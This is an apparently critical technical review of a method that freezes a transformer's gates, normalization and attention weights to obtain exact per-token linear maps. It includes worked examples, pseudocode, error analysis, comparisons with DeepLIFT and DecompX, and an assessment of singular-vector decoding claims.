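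$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{C h}{s} + \beta.$$

The $\beta$ at the end multiplies nothing, so it cannot go into the frozen matrix.

The position of the normalization doesn't affect the rule. Llama normalizes a copy of the residual stream before attention and before the MLP, which leaves the stream itself unchanged. BERT, an older transformer for classifying text, normalizes the stream after each addition, so its frozen denominators rescale everything that earlier layers have added to the stream.

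### Attention

Golden freezes the attention weights $a_{i,j}$ after the softmax and leaves the values variable. For one head, the matrix from position $j$ to position $i$ is then $a_{i,j}W_{OV}$, and a layer sums these matrices over its heads.

A case with a single number per token shows the arithmetic. Let the tokens be $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, with the second as the query. The scores are $x_2x_1 = 2$ and $x_2x_2 = 4$, and each token's value is the token itself. The softmax gives weights of 0.1192 and 0.8808, so the output is

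$$0.1192 \times 1 + 0.8808 \times 2 = 1.8808.$$

The two weights are the whole frozen map. Token 1 contributes 0.1192 and token 2 contributes 1.7616. (The number 0.8808 turns up again because a softmax over two scores is the sigmoid of their difference, which is 2 here.)

In this example, $x_2$ enters the computation as a query, a key and a value, and $x_1$ enters as a key and a value. The frozen map keeps only their use as values. If $x_1$ changes from 1 to 3, its score rises to 6, the two weights swap, and attention returns 2.8808. The map frozen at $x_1 = 1$ gives 2.1192, because it applies the old weights to the new value.

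The attention weights $a_{i,j}$ capture the effect of everything before the softmax, including the query and key matrices, the rotation that encodes word order, the normalization that Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 apply to queries and keys, and any limit on how far back a layer can attend. Changing any of these changes the weights but adds no matrix to the frozen map, so the recipe needs no special rule for a new way of encoding positions. For the same reason, someone who has only the frozen map can see that a token received a weight of 0.88 but not why.

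### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large models have a set of MLPs, called experts, in each layer instead of a single one. A small network called a router picks a few experts for each token and gives each of them a weight, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs. Because the router computes these weights from $h$ and they multiply the experts' outputs, they are gates too. With the choice of experts and their weights $\rho_e$ frozen, the layer becomes

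$$\sum_{e\ \text{chosen}} \rho_e\, W_{\text{down}}^{e}\,D^{e}(h)\,W_{\text{up}}^{e}.$$

Suppose the router gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and these experts, once frozen, multiply a signal by 2 and −1 respectively. The layer then multiplies the signal by 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. Experts that the router did not select have a gate of zero.

Golden tested only models with one MLP per layer, so this extension rests on algebra rather than a measured reconstruction, but the algebra is simple and there is little reason to doubt it. Routing makes the frozen map less stable, because a slight change in $h$ can replace one expert with another and abruptly change the layer's matrix.

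### Constants that multiply no embedding

The method requires linear layers and normalization layers without biases. To see why, suppose that a Swish unit computes $z$ as 1.5 from its input plus a bias of 0.5. The gate is still 0.8808, and it splits the output of 1.7616 into 1.3212 from the input and 0.4404 from the bias. Later layers multiply the bias's part by their own frozen matrices, and at the end of the network the reconstruction is

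$$y = \sum_i A_i(x)\,x_i + c(x).$$

Like the net bias of a ReLU denoiser, $c(x)$ changes with the input, because the gates it passes through do.

Only constants on the signal path contribute to $c(x)$. Those that feed into a gate just change its value.

| Where the constant enters | Effect once the gates are frozen |
|---|---|
| Queries or keys | None, because it only affects the attention weights |
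| Inside a Swish factor that is frozen as a whole | None, because it only affects the gate |
| Values | Adds to $c(x)$ |
| $W_{\text{up}}$, $W_{\text{down}}$ or the attention output | Adds to $c(x)$ |
| End of a LayerNorm | Adds to $c(x)$ |
| Learned position vector | Adds a term that uses the token's own matrix |

Qwen 2.5, for example, has biases on its queries, keys and values, but only the value biases leave a constant term. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so a value bias adds the same amount to the layer's output wherever the head attends.

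Learned position vectors are common in older models such as GPT-2. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the residual stream of these models as a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$ plus the contributions of all earlier components. The matrix $A_i(x)$ then multiplies the sum $e_i + p_i$. The reconstruction stays exact if this sum is treated as the input, but isolating the token embedding's contribution requires listing $A_i(x)\,p_i$ as a separate term.

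Some models also cap their output scores. Gemma 2 replaces each score $s$ with $30\tanh(s/30)$, which turns a score of 30 into 22.85. The cap comes after the unembedding, so it doesn't affect the reconstruction of the output embedding $y$. Reconstructing the capped scores as well requires multiplying the score of each word in the vocabulary by its own secant slope, which is 0.7616 for a score of 30. Gemma 3, the version in Golden's experiments, has no such cap.

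When a model does have biases, *Token-wise Decomposition* carries them through the network as one extra vector, which keeps the sum exact and gives no token credit for them. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) tried two alternatives in *DecompX*, a method for explaining the decisions of BERT-style classifiers. The first leaves the biases out, so the tokens' contributions no longer add up to the model's scores. The second divides each bias $b$ among the tokens in proportion to $|b \cdot z_k|$, where $z_k$ is token $k$'s part of the vector to which the layer adds the bias. For a bias of (1, 0) and parts of (3, 0) and (1, 2), these products are 3 and 1, so the first token gets three quarters of the bias.

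This division makes the contributions add up exactly again, but so would any other set of shares that sums to one. Nothing in the network determines which set to use, and Modarressi and colleagues chose theirs because it did well in preliminary tests. An exact sum over tokens can therefore depend on a convention as well as on which gates are frozen.

### Earlier methods with the same coefficients

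Secant slopes appeared in attribution methods, which give each input a score for its part in a prediction, years before Golden applied them to language models. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input, such as an all-black image. In its basic version, the Rescale rule, each activation gets the coefficient

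$$\frac{f(z)-f(z_0)}{z-z_0},$$

where $z_0$ is the value that reaches the activation on the reference input. The method multiplies these coefficients and the network's weights together from layer to layer, as the chain rule does with derivatives.

In a bias-free network whose activations return zero at zero, an all-zero reference makes every $z_0$ zero, and the coefficient becomes $f(z)/z$, the frozen gate. With biases the two differ. In the earlier example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the frozen gate is zero and $x$ gets no credit. DeepLIFT instead uses the slope of the line from the reference point to the actual one. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the coefficient is 0.5 and $x$ gets credit for the whole change in the network's output. The biases cancel because DeepLIFT explains the difference from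 the reference output rather than the output itself.

DeepLIFT's rules do not cover products of two signals. Ancona and colleagues show that its contributions for $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ do not add up to the change in the output, and found that it gave no meaningful results for recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. Transformers multiply signals in attention and gated MLPs, so secant slopes alone would not be enough, but holding one factor of each product constant solves the problem.

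Ancona and colleagues proved that layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a prediction's score among the units of each layer from the output backwards, also multiplies by $f(z)/z$ at each activation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that the ordinary gradient times the input never preserves the total score through LayerNorm, and extended the method to transformers by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominators as constants in the backward pass.

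The tests of DeepLIFT suggest that these coefficients have limits. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and used the scores to choose up to a fifth of an image's pixels to erase, so that the network would classify an 8, for example, as a 3 or a 6. DeepLIFT beat the gradient-based methods at this, but only with a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Using the Rescale rule on some layers instead made the results worse.

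They also tested it on artificial 200-letter DNA sequences, into which they had inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 recognize. One task was to detect whether both patterns were present. The Rescale rule and two gradient-based methods sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern no positive credit for this task. Using RevealCancel on the last hidden layer corrected the error.

A small example from the same work explains the failure. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (5, 3) the ReLU's gate is 1, so the frozen map is $x_1 - (x_1 - x_2) = x_2$, with coefficients of 0 and 1. It returns the correct output, 3, but gives $x_1$ a score of 0, even though lowering $x_1$ to 0 would lower the output to 0. RevealCancel gives each input a score of 1.5. Both sets of scores add up to exactly 3, so the sum does not explain why one rule is better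 than the other.

DecompX is closer to the frozen map of a language model. Modarressi and colleagues hold the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviations at their actual values and replace each activation with a line through the origin whose slope is $f(z)/z$. They also require the activation to be monotonic, ignoring GELU's slight dip for negative inputs, but the sum is exact without that condition. For example, GELU returns about −0.159 at −1, which is the input multiplied by a gate of about 0.159.

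The DecompX paper tested its method on versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained for sentiment analysis, judging whether one sentence follows from another, question answering and hate-speech detection. It replaced increasing numbers of the highest-scoring tokens with the model's mask token and measured how far accuracy fell. For BERT on the sentiment data, average accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX scores. It fell to 57.7% with ALTI, the best of the earlier methods that track vectors through the layers, and to 64.5% with integrated gradients, which average the gradient between a reference and the input. DecompX also lowered accuracy the most on the other three datasets, by a margin of about 4 to 8 points. In the reverse test, keeping only the 10% of tokens with the highest DecompX scores reduced accuracy by 2.64%, from 92.89%.

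These are large margins, but the comparison favored DecompX in one respect. Its scores have a sign and refer to the predicted class, so they could be used to identify the tokens that supported the prediction. ALTI leaves out the final classification layers, and for the gradient methods Modarressi and colleagues used the length of a vector, which has no sign. When they removed parts of DecompX one at a time, removing the classification layers hurt the results most. Removing the MLPs also clearly hurt, while removing the biases made little difference to the ranking. The MLP result is good evidence that a frozen MLP carries useful information. It isn't evidence for the secant slope in particular, because they didn't test any other way of making the MLP linear.

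DecompX also propagates only one vector per input token through the layers. This gives each token's contribution, $A_i(x)\,x_i$ in a bias-free model, which is all that a score requires, but DecompX never computes the matrix $A_i(x)$ itself. Its results don't determine the matrix either, because many different matrices map a given embedding to the same contribution.

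## Computing the frozen map of a whole language model

Freezing every gate turns each layer of a transformer into a matrix, and the product of those matrices is the frozen map of the whole model. Golden computes this product by differentiating a slightly edited copy of the model instead of multiplying the matrices.

### One block as a matrix

Attention moves information between positions, so a layer's matrix has to act on all positions at once. Stack the vectors of all $n$ positions into one long vector $H$ with $nd$ entries, where $d$ is the length of an embedding. Let $T_\ell$ be the frozen attention of layer $\ell$, including the normalization before it. It consists of $n \times n$ smaller matrices. The one that leads from position $j$ to position $i$ is the sum of $a_{i,j}W_{OV}N_j$ over the layer's heads, and it is zero when $j$ comes after $i$. Let $M_\ell$ be the frozen MLP with its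 normalization, which never mixes positions. The residual stream adds an identity matrix to each step:

$$H_\ell = (I + M_\ell)(I + T_\ell)\,H_{\ell-1} = B_\ell\,H_{\ell-1}.$$

After $L$ layers the stacked vector is $B_L \cdots B_1 x$. The matrix for token $i$ is the block of $B_L \cdots B_1$ that maps position $i$ to the last position, multiplied by the frozen final normalization.

Two tokens with a single number each, in a model without normalization, are enough for an example. In the first layer $W_{OV}$ is 0.4, and the second position puts weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the two tokens. The first position can only attend to itself. Suppose the frozen MLP multiplies by 0.5 at the first position and by −0.2 at the second. Then

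$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 0 \\ 0.08 & 1.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second layer, let $W_{OV}$ be 0.5, the attention weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the MLP's multipliers 1 and 0.5. This gives

$$B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 6.3 & 0 \\ 1.089 & 1.872 \end{pmatrix}.$$

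The bottom row is the frozen map, with coefficients of 1.089 for token 1 and 1.872 for token 2. Token 2's coefficient is 1.04 × 1.8, because no earlier position can attend to the last token, so its embedding stays in the last position. Token 1's embedding can move to the last position in either layer. Moving in the first layer contributes 0.08 × 1.8 = 0.144 to its coefficient, and moving in the second contributes 2.1 × 0.45 = 0.945. Golden's formula for the combined layers, a product of one $d \times d$ matrix per layer, leaves out these moves between positions, so as written it applies only to a prompt with one token.

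### Paths through two blocks

Multiplying out one block gives $I + T + M + MT$. These four terms are the possible paths: straight along the residual stream, through attention, through the MLP, or through attention and then the MLP. Two blocks have 4 × 4 = 16 paths:

$$B_2B_1 = \underbrace{I}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{T_1 + T_2 + T_2T_1}_{\text{attention only}} + \underbrace{M_1 + M_2 + M_2M_1}_{\text{MLPs only}} + \underbrace{M_1T_1 + M_2T_1 + T_2M_1 + \cdots}_{\text{nine paths through both}}$$

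The term $M_2T_1$, for example, covers information that attention moves in the first layer and the MLP processes in the second.

Paths can partly cancel, so a path with a large coefficient may matter little to the total. In the example, the path $T_1$ from token 1 to the last position has a coefficient of 0.1, while $M_1T_1$ has a coefficient of −0.02.

Elhage and colleagues expanded small attention-only models in this way and studied the paths one at a time. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and so $4^{28}$ paths, about 72 quadrillion, without counting attention heads separately. The frozen map is the sum of all these paths, and the sum alone isn't enough to determine how large any single path is.

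### Maps for single layers and modules

Any consecutive part of the product is also an exact linear map. The matrix $B_k \cdots B_1$ leads from the embeddings to the residual stream after layer $k$, and $B_L \cdots B_{k+1}$ leads from there to the end of the last layer. The attention module of layer $k$ adds

$$T_k\,B_{k-1} \cdots B_1\,x$$

to the stream, and the MLP then adds $M_k(I + T_k)\,B_{k-1} \cdots B_1\,x$. In a forum comment, Golden likewise describes the overall map as the product of each layer's detached Jacobians, and notes that the method can also isolate one layer's attention module. In software, this only requires starting or ending the derivative at a different vector. According to Golden, these partial maps also reproduce the vectors inside the model accurately.

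Like the map of the whole model, each layer's matrix changes with the prompt.

### The procedure

PyTorch, the software library that Golden used for most of this work, records each operation as a model runs. It then computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, working backward through the record from the output and multiplying by the derivative of each operation, following the chain rule. The command `detach` returns a quantity's value without its record. Later operations use the value as usual, but the backward computation treats it as a constant.

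For a Llama-style model, the full procedure is:

```
x     = embeddings of the prompt          # n vectors of length d
y     = model(x)                          # output embedding, last position

frozen_model = copy of model, with these changes in every layer:
    h / rms(h)                  becomes   h / detach(rms(h))
    softmax(scores) * values    becomes   detach(softmax(scores)) * values
    Swish(W_gate h) * (W_up h)  becomes   detach(Swish(W_gate h)) * (W_up h)
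and the same change in the final normalization

confirm that frozen_model(x) equals y

A_1, ..., A_n = jacobian(frozen_model, x) # n matrices, each d by d
y_hat = A_1 x_1 + ... + A_n x_n
error = norm(y_hat - y) / norm(y)
```

The position of each `detach` matters. In RMSNorm, for example, it applies only to the $h$ in the denominator. With all the gates detached, every operation being differentiated is linear, so the Jacobian is the frozen map itself.

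One backward pass starts from one entry of the output and gives the corresponding row of every token's matrix. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 output entries and needs that many backward passes, although software can run them in batches. Dividing a single word's score among the tokens takes only one forward and one backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this, also by detaching, and compares the method with a toolbox that replaces the backward step of every layer, using rules that also assign credit to queries and keys. Detaching was about 1.9 times as fast as the toolbox on a small BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

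### How a missing detach shows up

Checking that the edited model's output is unchanged only detects mistakes that break the model's ordinary computation. Detaching never alters a value, so the output stays the same even if a detach is missing or in the wrong place. The final comparison detects most of the remaining mistakes, and the size of the error often indicates the cause.

*Normalization.* If $v$ is the variance inside a LayerNorm, *XAI for Transformers* proves that a missing detach multiplies the total contribution passing back through the layer by

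$$1 - \frac{v}{v + \epsilon}.$$

With $v = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, this factor is about 0.00001, so the normalization's reconstructed output is almost zero. The same formula holds for RMSNorm, with the mean square in place of the variance. If the detach is missing from the final normalization, which everything passes through, the reconstruction is close to zero and the relative error is close to 1. If it is missing from the normalization before a single MLP, only that MLP's contribution disappears.

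*Gated MLPs.* Leaving the Swish factor attached often makes the computed contribution too large. For the hidden unit that received 2 from $W_{\text{gate}}h$ and 3 from $W_{\text{up}}h$, the derivative times the input is then 11.83, while the unit's actual output was 5.28.

*Attention.* In the earlier example with tokens 1 and 2, attention returned 1.88. Leaving the attention weights attached gives 2.30.

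Detaching too much also causes errors. If the whole normalized vector is detached instead of just its denominator, no derivative passes through that module, and its contribution drops out of the sum while the model's output stays the same.

Biases leave a gap between the summed contributions and the model's score even when the code is right. *XAI for Transformers* compared the two for a sentiment classifier and an image classifier, and found that the sums followed the scores closely but not perfectly. The paper attributes the remaining differences to biases in the linear layers. To separate this gap from programming errors, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the biases to zero, after which the contributions must add up to the score.

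None of these tests can detect which factor of a gated MLP someone has frozen, since either choice gives an exact reconstruction.

### Reconstruction errors

Golden checked the method on open models. The published paper focuses on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, up to Qwen 3 14B, and an appendix adds Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a version of Qwen 3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. The paper's first version also includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to four bits per weight.

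The error depends on how many digits the number format keeps. The rounding unit in this table is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent.

| Number format | Rounding unit | Golden's relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | about $10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-3}$ |
| Single precision (32 bits) | about $10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-6}$ |
| Double precision (64 bits) | about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | below $10^{-13}$ |

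The figures for half and single precision come from the first version, where Golden divided the standard deviation of the error by that of the output. The double-precision figure divides the norm of the error by the norm of the output, as in the procedure above. The two measures nearly agree when the entries of each vector average close to zero.

In double precision, Golden measured an error on the order of $10^{-14}$, about 50 times the rounding unit. Rounding that accumulates over dozens of layers could plausibly produce an error of this size. The paper gives the same ratio for its tolerance of $10^{-13}$, but that tolerance is about 450 times the rounding unit.

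The drop in error from one numerical format to the next is stronger evidence that the reconstruction is exact than any single error figure, because higher precision reduces rounding error but not the error from a missing term. If the method omitted a term worth one part in ten thousand of the output, rounding error would hide it in half precision, but single and double precision would both show an error of about $10^{-4}$.

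Golden names only one prompt for these checks, "The bridge out of Marin is the". The first version of the paper plots the results for six models, two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The published version also uses 100 short phrases, but to study the matrices' singular values and singular vectors, not the reconstruction error. Using one prompt is less of a weakness here than in most experiments, because the algebra applies to every prompt and a programming error would probably show up on the first one.

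Golden also multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings for the same prompt, and the result was far from the model's output. This is expected because a transformer is not homogeneous of degree one.

### Run time and memory

Computing the matrices for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B took about 10 seconds in single precision on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Golden reports 20 seconds for the same prompt on Qwen 3 14B in double precision, using a GPU with 40 GB. But 14 billion weights at eight bytes each fill about 112 GB, so they can't all have been on that GPU at once. The paper doesn't explain how the weights were handled, so the 20 seconds may be hard to reproduce.

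The matrices also take up space. Eight tokens of Llama 3.2 3B produce about 75 million entries, or 300 MB in single precision, and a prompt of 400 tokens would produce about 15 GB. A longer prompt still needs 3,072 backward passes, but each pass takes longer. These figures are for predicting a single token, and each further token has its own set of matrices.

### Leading singular vectors without the full matrix

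For longer prompts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration to compute only the largest singular values and their directions. This method only requires multiplying $A_i$ and its transpose by vectors, and automatic differentiation computes these products without constructing the whole matrix.

Multiplying a vector by $A_i$ and then by $A_i^\top$ scales its component along each input direction $v_k$ by $s_k^2$, so repeating this makes the component with the largest singular value dominate. For example, the earlier matrix that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(3x_2,\ 0.1x_1)$ has singular values 3 and 0.1. Starting from (1, 1), one round gives (0.01, 9) and a second gives (0.0001, 81), which points almost exactly along the leading input direction, (0, 1).

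Lanczos iteration keeps the vector from every round and makes each new one perpendicular to the earlier ones. It then finds the best approximations to several leading singular directions at once within the small space that these vectors span, while simple repetition finds only the first direction. Each token's matrix needs its own series of rounds.

Golden used this method on Gemma 3 4B to find the top 16 singular vectors for each token in prompts of up to 100 tokens. On a processor with 80 GB of memory, the longest prompt was just over 400 tokens, with only one singular vector computed per token. For a model the size of Llama 3.2 3B, 16 singular values and their input and output directions contain about 1% as many numbers as the full matrix.

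The shortened reconstruction is no longer exact. Golden acknowledges this loss but does not report its size, which can't be calculated from the singular values alone because it also depends on how the token's embedding lines up with the input directions. For the matrix above, the input (1, 0.01) produces the output (0.03, 0.1). Keeping only the leading piece gives (0.03, 0), a relative error of 96%, even though the discarded singular value is 30 times smaller than the one that remains. The figure of $10^{-13}$ applies to the full matrices, so anyone who uses the shortened version should measure its reconstruction error separately.

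### Exactness for any weights

The double-precision result is strong evidence that the algebra is right and that Golden's code applies it correctly. It also shows that the tested models contain no nonlinear step that the recipe does not cover. So if these matrices are used to divide the output among tokens or layers, the parts add up to what the model computed.

The exact reconstruction is not evidence of how a model makes its predictions. If every weight in Llama 3.2 3B were replaced with a random number, the model would produce gibberish, but its gates would still multiply linear signals, and freezing them would reproduce the gibberish just as precisely. Golden did not run this experiment, but the outcome isn't in doubt because the derivation doesn't depend on the weights' values. The bias test that Arras and colleagues suggest relies on the same fact. Setting the biases to zero changes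 the model and may ruin its predictions, but the contributions must still add up to the model's output.

A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned about bridges or has learned nothing. Golden writes that the method gives a more exact representation for interpretation than other methods do, which is true in the sense that its numerical error is lower. In the forum comment, Golden also attributes the matrices' success at steering a model's responses to their exactness. But steering multiplies the matrices from one prompt by the embeddings of another, where the matrices are no longer exact, so something else must explain the success.

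Evidence about what a model has learned has to come from the contents of the matrices, which depend on the weights. A useful control would be to compute the same matrices for an untrained copy of the model and see which of their properties disappear.

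## What has been read from the map's singular vectors

A frozen map contains millions of numbers, and Golden makes it readable by turning the map's singular vectors into words. These word lists are the main evidence that the maps reflect something a model has learned. They come from one prompt studied layer by layer, 100 short phrases in two models, and three pilot attempts to steer a model's answers.

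### Turning vectors into words

Golden interprets the right and left singular vectors of a token's matrix differently. A right singular vector is a direction in the space of input embeddings, so Golden compares it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A left singular vector is a direction in the output, so Golden multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with $y$, and lists the words with the highest scores.

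The map's rows and columns can be decoded the same way as its singular vectors. A row holds the weights used to compute one output entry from the token's embedding, so it is compared with the input embeddings. A column is the output produced by one unit of a single input entry, so it is passed through the unembedding. Golden decodes the rows and columns with the largest norms.

The earlier matrix, which sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(3x_2,\ 0.1x_1)$, has the leading input direction (0, 1) and the leading output direction (1, 0). If "Marin" has the embedding (0.1, 1) and "bridge" has (1, 0.2), the input direction has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with "Marin" and 0.196 with "bridge". If the unembedding has the row (2, 0) for "most" and (−1, 2) for "exit", the output direction gives "most" a score of 2 and "exit" a score of −1. The leading piece of the matrix therefore maps the embedding of "Marin"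 to a vector that raises the score of "most".

However, the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The directions (0, −1) and (−1, 0) describe the same piece of the matrix, but now "exit" ranks first. Only the sign of $v_k \cdot x_i$ determines which list of words the piece supports on the actual input, and Golden's description of the decoding omits it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which decodes directions inside a model with another tool, avoids the problem by reporting both the highest- and lowest-scoring words.

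Every vector also has a nearest token, even if the vector means nothing. If the embeddings of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens pointed in random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the best match for a random vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. A list of nearest tokens can't show whether the matches are closer than that.

### The bridge prompt

Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". Golden found that the largest rows of the map's matrices matched words from the prompt, including "bridge", "Marin" and "is", while the largest columns gave possible next words such as "most" and "first". Similarly, the right singular vectors matched variants of the prompt's words, along with others that had no clear connection to it, and "most" was the strongest word among the left singular vectors. The input and output directions differ here, as one would expect when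 a model predicts a word from other words, whereas in a denoiser they nearly coincide.

Other models predict different words, "Golden" for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B and "only" for Qwen 3. Across the models, the left singular vectors decode to words about bridges and the local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge.

Part of this result follows from exactness alone. Written in singular vectors, the reconstruction is

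$$y = \sum_i \sum_k s_{i,k}\,(v_{i,k}\cdot x_i)\,u_{i,k}.$$

If one piece is much larger than all the others together, $y$ points along that piece's left vector, or directly against it. With the correct sign, the vector gives the same word ranking as $y$ under the unembedding, so it decodes to the predicted word and the runners-up, as it would in a network with random weights.

In each model, Golden found the largest singular values in the first token's matrix, so that matrix's leading left vector is the most likely to repeat the output in this way. The right vectors are more informative, as are the left vectors of pieces too small to determine the output, because the reconstruction could be exact without any of them decoding to something related to the prompt.

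### A stable rank close to one

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values of 3 and 0.1, it is 9.01/9, or about 1.001. Golden computed the stable rank for each token of 100 short phrases, such as "Will break" and "The old man". For the first token, it averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For later tokens, Qwen's values were higher than Llama's.

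The two first-token averages may not describe the same kind of token. Llama's prompts start with a beginning-of-text marker, but Qwen's don't. The paper doesn't make clear whether 1.06 is the average for the marker or for the first actual word.

Golden concludes from the low rank that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation. The averages can't establish that. A stable rank of 1.06 means that the squares of all the other singular values add up to 6% of the square of the largest. That 6% could come from a single second value about a quarter as large as the first, or from 3,071 values each less than half a percent of it. In the second case, adding a few more singular vectors would not recover what is missing.

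The error also depends on the input, which is why dropping the small piece in the earlier example removed 96% of the output. Even a small error can change the predicted word. Suppose the leading pieces give "most" a score of 10.0 and "only" a score of 9.8, and the remaining pieces add −0.2 to "most" and 0.3 to "only". The shortened map predicts "most", but the full map predicts "only", by 10.1 to 9.8.

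A stable rank near 1 shows that one direction dominates a token's matrix, but not whether a model could do without the others. Golden reports no direct test of this. Such a test would keep only the leading one, four or sixteen pieces of every token's matrix, rebuild $y$ from them, and count how often the predicted word stays the same.

Golden also reports no comparison with random weights, and low stable rank can arise without training. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proves this for a different matrix, whose columns are the vectors of the tokens in a sequence. In an untrained transformer, the frequency of the most common token limits that matrix's stable rank. If one token makes up a quarter of the sequence, the stable rank of the embedding matrix is at most about 4. The proof doesn't cover frozen maps, but it is a good reason to run the comparison with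 random weights.

First tokens need a separate control. In many trained language models, the vector at the first position has a few extremely large entries from an early layer onward. An MLP unit that writes such a vector adds a large rank-one term to the frozen map, built from one column of $W_{\text{down}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{up}}$. If later layers preserve this term, it will dominate the first token's matrix and bring its stable rank close to 1, whatever the phrase is about.

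With Llama's marker, the phrase has especially little influence. The first position can attend only to itself, so the marker's vector at any given layer is the same for every prompt. The prompt affects only how strongly later positions attend to the marker and what they do with the result.

Golden calls it surprising that the marker's matrix had a lower stable rank than the first word's, and attributes the large singular values of first tokens to the way position and meaning mix in the map. Very large activations could explain both observations. The paper doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, for example by reporting the spectrum after removing the large entries.

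### Words that appear in later layers

The map from the embeddings to any layer's output is also exact, so Golden decoded the top three left vectors of each such map for the bridge prompt. The vectors for early layers decoded only to unrelated fragments. In the table for Qwen 3 14B, Golden says clear concepts appear at layer 25 and compares their appearance to a phase change.

For the word "out", the leading singular vector gives fragments such as "akedown" and "eway" at layer 20, then words such as "hardest" and "exit" at layer 25 and "highway" and "bottleneck" at layer 28. The model's prediction, "only", ranks first at layer 29 and again from layer 31 on. In Llama 3.1 8B, the words change from general terms for bridges to names around San Francisco, such as "Oakland", and then to "Golden".

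The table probably describes Qwen 3 8B, not Qwen 3 14B. Golden labels the same table Qwen 3 8B in the first version of the paper, and the layer numbers fit that label. The tables for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B both stop two layers before the last one. This table stops at layer 33, which is two before the last in Qwen 3 8B, since that model has 36 layers numbered from zero. Qwen 3 14B has 40 layers.

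The change at layer 25 is also less sharp than the comparison with a phase change suggests. For the final "the", the leading vector already gives "largest", "smallest" and "fastest" at layer 20. For "is", it gives "first", "fourth" and "largest" at layer 24, "note" and "abortions" at layer 25, and "only", "first" and "last" at layer 26. An arbitrary change of sign could explain the unrelated words at layer 25, because a reversed vector gives the words that the original ranks lowest.

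Golden's lists can't show whether early layers lack these concepts or whether the unembedding is unsuited to decoding them. Training fits the unembedding to the final layer's output. Applying it to earlier layers is called the logit lens, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a better approximation in late layers than in earlier ones.

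In Llama 3.2 3B, Golden projected each layer's top two singular vectors onto those of the final layer. They first shifted toward the final ones at layer 11, but the word "only" did not become readable until layer 19. The map was already moving toward its final form while its words were still unreadable, which suggests that the dictionary used to decode them was the problem.

The Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic, decodes middle-layer vectors into words. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* describes the lens as taking the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one, averaging it over many prompts and positions, and then applying the unembedding. Decoding Golden's vectors this way would help show when the concepts really appear.

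Another useful comparison would be with the residual stream. If one piece dominates the map to layer 25, its left vector is close to the model's own vector at that layer, which anyone can decode with the logit lens without computing the map. Golden doesn't compare the two lists of decoded tokens, so it is hard to say how much of the progression from bridges to "only" depends on the frozen map.

Golden also measured stable rank by depth in Llama 3.2 3B. It fell steadily for the map from the embeddings to each layer. It fell the same way for the maps to the attention and MLP outputs, apart from a slight rise at layer 3. For each layer's own map, it had a large peak near the end of the model.

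Matrix multiplication can account for at least some of the decline. A matrix with singular values of 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.25. If three such matrices in a row stretch the same directions, their product has singular values of 8 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.02, even though all three have the same stable rank. A falling stable rank therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is narrowing its options to one word.

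### Llama and Qwen compared

Golden also decoded the left vectors for the 100 phrases in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B, and sorted them into four patterns.

| Pattern | Phrases out of 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The leading vectors of both models give common next words | 21 | "To see": "the", "a" and "what" in both |
| Llama's second and third vectors are more abstract than Qwen's | 14 | "Will break": "confidentiality" for Llama, "neck" for Qwen |
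| Qwen's second and third vectors include related words in other languages | 38 | "The fresh bread smelled": Chinese words for "sniff" and "fragrance" |
| Qwen's second or third vector consists largely of word fragments | 33 | "While walking": "ection", "ing" and "eer" |

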